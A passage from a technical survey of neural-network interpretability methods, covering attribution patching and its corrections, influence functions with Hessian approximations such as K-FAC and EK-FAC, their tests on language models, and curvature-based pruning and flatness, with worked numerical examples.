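One can compute $H\delta$ without storing $H$ by differentiating $\delta^{\top}\nabla_a M$ with respect to $a$. Most of the relevant curvature came from the network after the patched component. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own nonlinearity and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$).

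For the attention weight above, the second-order term is $-0.079$. Adding it brings the estimate only to $-0.098$, because the curve is nearly straight as well as flat at $z = 6$. Zhang and Wang handle large changes by splitting the patch into steps and applying the correction at each step, which gives $-0.920$ with five steps. Integrated Gradients along the same path would reach $-0.878$ with enough steps, by the argument that proves completeness.

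They tested attention heads on tasks including factual recall and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
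|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The 41 per cent error on the factual task is harder to explain. Integrated Gradients becomes exact as the number of steps grows, so either ten steps were far too few or the estimate and the true effect differed in some other way.

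A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. In the attention example the ratio is 4, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as running a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with true patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for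 attribution patching.

The most striking case they report concerns whole layers. Kramár and colleagues worked mostly with single neurons and parts of attention heads, and they mention that Nanda suspects attribution patching works less well on larger components because patching them changes more at once. This difference in component size may explain why one group found attribution patching useful and the other found it almost worthless.

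RelP misses the effects of queries and keys because it treats attention weights as constants. In the attention example, its score would be exactly zero. The comparison by Jafari and colleagues covers the outputs of attention and MLP layers and the running total that layers add to, but not queries or keys.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that many components' errors have the same sign within a prompt. They patch a small sample of components exactly, add the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components, and use the remaining computing time to patch those with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and on factual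 recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

The reliability of attribution patching on one model is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Zhang and Wang found rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) between attribution patching and true patching from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation ($r = 0.089$, $p = 0.49$) for $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. For one type of altered instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

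### From scores to circuits

Researchers use these scores to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Zhang and Wang note that large-scale circuit tracing by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025 and Sofroniew and colleagues in 2026 applies attribution to learned features instead of heads or neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns. They become the nodes of an attribution graph, where CAGE uses tokens, and the scores determine which nodes and connections to keep.

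The scores make large graphs practical to compute, but they are estimates. Testing a connection requires suppressing or replacing the source feature in the original model and checking whether the target feature and the answer change as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, treats this causal verification as a separate task from discovering the circuit.

Errors matter most for components near the cut-off for inclusion. On GPT-2's IOI task, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads that true patching ranked highest, and the second-order correction recovered all 20. One head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th. A method that is accurate for single components may not be accurate for connections, or the reverse.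 GIM, a method designed to find faithful connections, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tests of single components.

A circuit can be wrong even if the score of each single component is exact. In the running example, treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two components whose values are changed from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. As with occlusion, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both does. Attribution patching correctly estimates zero for each, so a circuit built from these scores would leave out the two components that produce the whole output. Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated effects of single components do not show that a circuit is faithful when one intervenes on all of it together.

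Kramár and colleagues' check for missed components can detect some of these joint effects. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average result when a given component is in the subset with the average when it is not. If each feature in the running example has a 0.1 probability of being in the subset, this comparison gives $x_1$ an effect of $-0.1$, since $x_2$ is also patched a tenth of the time.

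## Influence functions and the training examples behind a behaviour

Scores for tokens and components trace a behaviour to the prompt or to a part of the network, but not to the training data that produced it. Influence functions estimate how the behaviour would change if the model were retrained with one training example left out. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

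### Deriving the formula

Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples, $L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$, and reaches the minimum $\theta^*$. To remove an example $z$ gradually, add $\varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$ to this average. At $\varepsilon = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the example's own term has cancelled. For each $\varepsilon$, the best weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfy

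$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the loss Hessian. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated change in the weights when $z$ is gone. For any quantity $\phi(\theta)$ that one wants to explain, the chain rule then gives

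$$\phi(\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*) \approx \frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The gradient on the right describes how the example's loss changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, and the gradient on the left converts that change into a change in $\phi$. Usually $\phi$ is the model's loss on some query, so a positive score means that removing the example would raise that loss and that the example supported the model's answer.

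For example, a model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6 by least squares has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss on a number $y$ is $\frac12(\theta - y)^2$. Training gives $\theta^* = 3$. The second derivative of every term is 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the estimate by $\frac13 \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$. The true change is $-1.5$, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

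The predicted change is too small because the formula uses the full Hessian, even though removing the 6 also removes a third of the curvature. Dividing $-1$ by the remaining $\frac23$ gives the correct change. With $n$ numbers, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, so the error for a thousand numbers is only about 0.1 per cent. Curvature in $\phi$ adds another error. For a query with the correct value 4, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 1, but the actual rise is 2.625.

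Users estimate the effect of removing several examples by adding up the examples' scores. For the 2 and the 6 together, the sum is $-0.67$, while the true change is $-2$. The error grows with the share of the data removed.

### Where deep networks depart from the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that removing an example changes the weights only slightly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these conditions.

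Developers seldom train a network until the gradient is zero. If training on the three numbers had stopped at an estimate of 2.5, the formula would predict that removing the 6 changes the estimate by $-1.17$. Continuing to train without the 6 would lower the estimate to 1.5, a change of $-1$. But finishing training with the 6 would have raised it to 3, so the effect of removing the 6 is still $-1.5$. Neither the formula nor the continued training separates the effect of the example from the effect of more training.

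The Hessian of a network also tends to be singular. Suppose we replace the model's single number with the product of two weights, $ab$. Every pair with $ab = 3$ is now a minimum. Moving along this curve does not change the loss, so the Hessian at these minima has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. Away from the minima, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues. At $a = b = 0.5$, its eigenvalues are $2.75$ and $-2.25$.

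Retraining a network on the same data can lead to a different minimum if the initial weights or the order of examples change. Removing one example among millions may have a much smaller effect than this random variation. In that case, comparing the original network with a single network retrained without the example mostly measures noise.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Even with a suitable minimum, nobody can store the Hessian of a large network, let alone invert it. Most methods begin by replacing it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$. If $D_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, then

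$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^{\top} C_i D_i}_{G} + R.$$

The remainder $R$ contains the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. Dropping $R$ treats the network as linear in its weights. With the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. At $a = b = 0.5$ in the product model, for example, the eigenvalues of $G$ are 0 and 0.5. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that $R$ is small when the network predicts its training data almost perfectly.

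Damping deals with the remaining zeros by adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the inverse becomes $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse hardly changes in a direction with curvature 10, but it falls from 1,000 to about 91 in a direction with curvature 0.001. Damping therefore suppresses the flat directions, where the undamped formula predicts the largest movements.

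Koh and Liang computed the product $u = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$, known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product, without inverting a matrix. Their iterative method starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

$$u \leftarrow u - \alpha\big[(G + \lambda I)u - \nabla\phi\big].$$

Each step needs only the product of $G$ with a vector, which software can compute from a batch of training examples without forming $G$. If the step size $\alpha$ is small enough, $u$ converges to the right value. The program then takes the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of every training example, so it needs to solve for $u$ only once per search of the data.

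The estimate converges slowly in flat directions. Suppose there are two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the gradient of $\phi$ is 1 in both, and there is no damping. The correct values of $u$ are 1 and 100, but ten steps from zero with $\alpha = 0.5$ give 0.999 and 4.9. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ steps acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. In this example the extra damping is 0.2, which would give 4.8 in the flat direction. A user who stops early therefore gets a heavily damped estimate, perhaps without knowing it, and avoiding this may take thousands of steps.

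K-FAC avoids the iteration by giving the matrix a simple structure. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the loss is the product of the layer's input activations, $a$, and the gradient arriving at its outputs, $s$. K-FAC treats these two as independent across examples and approximates the block by

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[ss^{\top}],$$

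where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries. The two factors have only a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the approximate block.

The independence assumption fails when examples that activate a layer strongly also produce large gradients. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and $a^2$ and $s^2$ are both 4 on a quarter of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets 1, so it overestimates the inverse curvature by a factor of four.

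EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix but corrects the scale along each one, using another pass over the data to compute the average squared gradient in that direction. In the one-weight layer, this gives the correct value of 4. In a larger layer, the eigenvectors may differ from the true directions of curvature, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query gradient and the example gradient. This takes little compute but can reverse a ranking. Suppose the curvatures along two parameter axes are 1 and 0.01, and the query gradient is $(1, 1)$. An example with gradient $(1, 0)$ scores 1, and one with gradient $(0, 0.1)$ scores 0.1. With the inverse Hessian included, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 10.

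TrackStar falls between these extremes. In place of the Hessian, it uses the average products of gradient entries, taken from both queries and training examples. It works with gradients compressed by random projections. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients for all the methods they compared and scaled each gradient to unit length. The scaling stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the results, but the score then measures similarity and no longer predicts the change in the output.

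### What the estimates track

Koh and Liang reported that the approximations remained informative for neural networks, where the theory no longer holds. Basu, Pope and Feizi challenged this in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, Basu et al. found that the estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that their quality depended on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of query.

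Epifano and colleagues re-examined the result in 2023 and attributed part of the fragility to how the earlier experiments measured it. They also concluded that regularisation alone would not solve the problem. In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced much of the leave-one-out error to random initialisation and training. If repeating the same retraining gives different results, disagreement with one run is only weak evidence against the formula.

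Bae and colleagues (2022) separated the discrepancy into several causes besides randomness, including damping, incomplete training, errors in the iterative solution and whether retraining starts from the old weights. They argued that influence estimates for networks approximate what they called the proximal Bregman response function, not leave-one-out retraining. This function describes what happens when one reduces the trained network's fit to one example while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to their current values.

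The three numbers show the difference. With a damping of $\lambda = 1$, as large as the curvature itself, the influence formula predicts a change of $-0.5$ when the 6 goes. The proximal response minimises

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12(\theta - 3)^2}_{\text{stay close in output}} - \underbrace{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12(\theta - 6)^2}_{\text{fit the 6 less}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - 3)^2}_{\text{stay close in weight}},$$

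which gives $-0.6$. Retraining gives $-1.5$. With more data the damped formula and the proximal response converge, but retraining still produces a change about twice as large.

This explains why influence scores can be consistent and useful without predicting the result of retraining, but it also limits what users can claim from them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets its scores as how a trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight, not as a direct forecast of a model trained without that sentence. That response may be the better quantity for tracing why the present network behaves as it does, but someone deciding whether to delete a contributor's data and retrain needs the forecast.

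### Whether better Hessians help

If the formula is only approximate, a more accurate Hessian need not give more accurate scores. Hong and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. To limit the effect of noise, they used the linear datamodelling score. They retrained the network on 100 random subsets, each containing half the data, and predicted each subset's effect on a query by adding up the scores of its examples. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results. They used 50 random seeds, which required retraining about 5,000 networks per setting.

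More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The full Hessian scored highest or about the same as the Gauss–Newton matrix, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix with one block per layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For networks with eight layers, the table shows the percentage that each step from the full Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error in the inverse and to the total loss in the datamodelling score.

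| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Loss in score, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Loss in score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| One block per layer | 6.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | $-2.3$ | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

After 10 passes through the data, dropping the network's own curvature caused very little of the numerical error but most of the loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 passes, the network fitted its data well and this step hardly mattered, as the theory predicts. Ignoring curvature between layers then did more harm than any other step. Hong and colleagues conclude that the Kronecker factorisation was the main source of degradation. This holds for the numerical error but not always for attribution quality, because the size of an error in the inverse does not reliably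 predict how much it reduces that quality.

Wang and colleagues found larger gains in more realistic networks. Their method, ASTRA, runs the iterative solution but multiplies each correction by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix, so flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones. With suitable settings, its first step from zero gives the EK-FAC answer, and further steps improve on it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

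In many of Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining. Averaging the scores from several trained networks often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged scores reached 0.6 with ASTRA but only 0.25 with EK-FAC, which makes further simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers. When they restricted the calculation to directions of high curvature, the correlation fell substantially. Methods that discard or heavily damp the flat directions may therefore lose much of the signal.

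A correlation of 0.6 is evidence against the claim that influence functions fail in deep networks, but it is too low to show that they rank individual examples reliably. The test also sums scores over half the training set, so errors for single examples can cancel. A method could predict these sums reasonably well and still rank the wrong image first.

Bayesian influence functions take another route and use no Hessian. Instead of a single set of weights, they sample many sets near the trained one, favouring those with a low training loss. The estimated effect of removing an example is the covariance, across these samples, between the example's loss and the quantity of interest:

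$$\mathbb{E}[\phi]_{-z} - \mathbb{E}[\phi] \approx \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(\theta),\, \ell(z, \theta)\big).$$

For the three numbers, sampling $\theta$ with a density proportional to $e^{-3L(\theta)}$ gives a mean of 3 and a variance of $\frac13$. The covariance between $\theta$ and $\frac12(\theta - 6)^2$ is exactly $-1$, which matches the classical prediction. In a network the two can differ, because the samples also reflect higher-order terms of the loss. Sampling replaces inverting the Hessian, so a singular Hessian causes no difficulty, but the sampling itself takes computation. The user must also decide how far the samples may lie from the trained weights, which is much like choosing the amount of damping.

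### From small networks to language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models of up to about 50 billion parameters. They searched a huge dataset for several queries at once, computing each training gradient only once per batch of queries. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study's main qualitative finding was that the signal depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. In larger models, however, the influential passages shared less vocabulary with the query and were related to it more abstractly.

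Tests on facts were less encouraging. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The 500 most influential documents included one that supported the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a fact. BM25 is a standard text-search formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

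A passage that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences thought to teach a particular property. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered one answered incorrectly. They then scored each training sentence by subtracting its influence on the wrong version of a test item from its influence on the right one, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

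The following percentages are for grammar in the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
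| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was best throughout. BM25 did about as well on the word order of questions and worse on the first two properties, but it scored 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". This was largely because Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if it contained a reflexive pronoun, and a search for "himself" or "herself" automatically finds such sentences.

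Each fact links two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. TrackStar, the best influence method for facts, found sentences mentioning both entities at most 35 per cent of the time in the mixed corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse, but it was at a disadvantage because the scoring subtracts the score for one version of a fact from the score for the other. The right and wrong versions differ only in the answer, so BM25 ends up searching for the answer alone. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct version, BM25 improved substantially.

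The standard of comparison for the factual results is also less reliable. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing the supporting sentences only lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Each setting used only one random seed, so some of the 261 may have changed by chance. The models may also have learned many facts from sentences that mention only one of the two entities involved. Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten, 66 per cent mentioned only one entity and 19 per cent mentioned both.

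Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent of those sentences, and some also belonged to the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their rescaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The fragments are an artefact of the method, but the single-entity sentences may be real evidence.

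Their comparison of curvature methods seems to conflict with that of Hong and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for EK-FAC. On the grammar tests, EK-FAC averaged 56.1 per cent and K-FAC 55.9 with the same damping, and the two methods' rankings were almost identical. But Hong and colleagues used no damping, and they measured how well each method predicted the results of retraining. Damping reduces differences between small eigenvalues, which may explain why EK-FAC's correction of the eigenvalues made so little difference here.

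### Removing the influential sentences

Searching for sentences with a known property cannot show whether the other high-scoring sentences matter. Dai and colleagues tested whether they do by removing them from the training data. They first trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. They then retrained each model without these sentences, using the same initial weights and data order.

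Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on unseen test pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models. The additional fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had a smaller effect than removing the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

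This is the most direct evidence that influence scores identify training data that matters to a language model's behaviour. It also changes how to interpret the retrieval results of Sindlinger and colleagues, because a retrieval test could count a sentence with only part of a phenomenon's structure as a miss even though the model had learned from it. Of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences overall, a median of only 5.7 per cent contained the phenomenon directly, but many of the rest had part of its structure. For a test of reflexives after a long subject with a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause.

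For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them reduced accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. However, Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, so the comparison does not show that direct evidence is less useful. The largest falls in accuracy also tended to occur for phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, accuracy was only 31 per cent before any removal, which is worse than guessing. Removing data may have changed the models' preference for the wording of the test sentences more than their grammatical ability.

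The experiment validates 60,000 sentences as a group, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, but not their individual scores. Dai and colleagues say it does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Redundancy is also a problem, as it was for occlusion, because a thousand sentences that teach the same thing may each have almost no influence alone.

### Scoring pixels inside training images

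An influential training image still leaves the user to guess which part of it mattered. Training feature attribution combines the two kinds of explanation by treating the influence score as a function of the training image and attributing that score to the image's pixels. If $u = H^{-1}\nabla\phi$ is fixed for the query, the derivative for pixel $j$ of a training image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\frac1n\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\Big[u^{\top}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big((x, y), \theta^*\big)\Big].$$

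This involves derivatives with respect to both pixels and weights, and requires one more backward pass. Koh and Liang had already used such a derivative to design barely visible changes to training images that altered a network's predictions on test images. The formula holds the Hessian fixed, although changing a training image would change the Hessian slightly.

A linear version of the wolf classifier shows how it works. Let $x_1$ stand for a wolf's shape and $x_2$ for snow, and let the wolf score be $0.2x_1 + 0.6x_2$. The training photo is a wolf in snow, $(1, 1)$, with the target 1. The query is a husky in snow, $(0, 1)$. If the Hessian is the identity and we leave out the factor $1/n$, the photo's influence on the husky's score is

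$$(0.2x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 1)\,x_2 = -0.2.$$

Removing the photo would therefore lower the husky's wolf score, so the photo contributed to the mistake. Integrated Gradients, with an empty image as the baseline, splits the $-0.2$ into $0.1$ for the wolf's shape and $-0.3$ for the snow. The harmful influence comes from the snow. The shape slightly reduces it, because the model fits the photo better when the shape is present and so learns less from the photo.

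The plain gradient gives $(0.2, 0.4)$ instead. Its value for snow has the opposite sign because a little more snow in the photo would reduce the model's error on it and weaken the photo's effect on the weights. Users of training feature attribution have to choose a feature method, a baseline, a Hessian approximation and a damping value. An error in any of these can produce a convincing patch of snow in the map. To test the explanation directly, users can retrain the model with the snow edited out of the influential photos and check whether the husky's score falls.

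## Loss curvature as a measure of what weights do

Influence functions use the loss Hessian to trace a behaviour to training examples. The Hessian can also score the weights, because it predicts how much changing them raises the loss. Moving a distance $t$ from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$ raises the loss by about $\frac12\sigma t^2$, so the same small step raises it far more along a high-curvature direction than along a flat one.

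### The cost of deleting a weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used this to decide which weights a network could do without. Deleting a weight $w$ changes it by $-w$, so the second-order estimate of the cost is

$$s = \tfrac12 h w^2,$$

where $h$ is the weight's diagonal entry in the loss Hessian. They called $s$ the weight's saliency. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.05. Deleting the smallest weights first would remove the more important one.

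The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is nearly quadratic. Le Cun and colleagues also assumed that deleting several weights together raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, which let them ignore the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. The full Hessian of their network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million entries, but computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

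The network read handwritten digits from zip codes. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. The summed saliencies predicted the loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the weights. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, because the neglected higher-order terms and interactions between weights had become important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60 per cent of the weights with almost no effect on performance. Because retraining changes the remaining weights, this result doesn't show that the deleted weights did nothing in the original network.

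Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found large off-diagonal entries in every Hessian they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the remaining weights when it deletes one. It looks for the change $\delta$ that sets weight $q$ to zero and raises $\frac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ the least. The solution is

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

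where $e_q$ is the unit vector for weight $q$. If $H$ is diagonal, $s_q$ is the same as the Optimal Brain Damage score.

Suppose two weights are both 1, each with a curvature of 1, and their off-diagonal entry is 0.8. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each 0.18, because when it deletes one weight it raises the other to 1.8, which compensates for most of the deleted weight's effect. A weight with a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score may therefore contribute a lot to the present network.

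Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR from different starting points, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always deleted a weight that the network could spare. The other methods sometimes deleted a necessary weight, and in the case they illustrate, retraining could not repair the damage. On three benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that were as accurate as earlier networks with 58, 39 and 39.

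### The same function with a different curvature

The model $f(x) = abx$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, its loss is $\frac12(ab - 1)^2$. Wherever $ab = 1$, the loss is zero and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the top eigenvalue is 2. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ it is 100.01, although the model computes exactly the same function. The difference comes from the size of the weights. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first case, but from 1 to 2 in the second.

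Each weight's saliency is $\frac12 a^2b^2 = 0.5$ at both settings, which is exactly how much the loss rises when that weight is deleted. But the two saliencies sum to 1, while deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.5, because deleting either one already makes the output zero. Including the Hessian's off-diagonal entries makes the prediction worse, at 2, because the loss is far from quadratic over such a large change.

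In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to challenge the popular idea that networks perform better on new data at flat minima, where the training loss stays low in a wide region around the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that this can make the top Hessian eigenvalue at any minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero. In deeper networks, it can make many eigenvalues large at once. The rescaled network makes the same predictions on new data, so its sharpness cannot explain how well it generalises.

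Measuring the volume of the low-loss region does not solve the problem, because Dinh and colleagues showed that for these networks the region around every minimum has infinite volume. It extends along the equivalent weights out to infinity. More general changes of coordinates can also make a minimum flatter. For example, writing a weight as $\theta = c\eta$ and treating $\eta$ as the weight multiplies the curvature by $c^2$, which reduces it when $|c| < 1$.

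*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes gradients too, so the same objection would count against training by gradient descent. That is true, but gradient descent only has to reach a low loss, whereas comparing the curvature of two networks requires values that mean the same thing in both. The paper instead objects to flatness because L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small, should make minima sharper. For example, the curvature of the classification loss $\log(1 + e^{-w})$ falls from 0.105 at $w = 2$ to 0.0066 at $w = 5$, only because the larger weight makes the classifier more confident.

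Another reply is to design a measure that rescaling cannot change, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) aims to do. In the product model, multiplying each weight's curvature by the square of the weight achieves this. The result, which is twice the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, is 1 at both settings.

Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that among the minima ordinary training finds, flatter ones have tended to generalise better. Their objection is compatible with this because ordinary training does not apply arbitrary rescalings. Flatness may therefore be a useful sign of good generalisation without causing it.

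### Separating memorisation from shared computation

Comparing directions within a single network avoids part of this problem. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature this way to find the parts of a language model that recite memorised text.

Earlier work found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which makes the directions used for memorisation flatter than those that many examples share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised example and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the memorised one. Merullo and colleagues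 describe the sharp directions as largely cancelling in the average, but "diluted" is more accurate, since the curvature they measure is never negative.

They worked with OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and computed the two K-FAC factors for each weight matrix $W$. If $v_j$ are the eigenvectors of the activation factor and $u_i$ those of the gradient factor, the matrix splits exactly into components:

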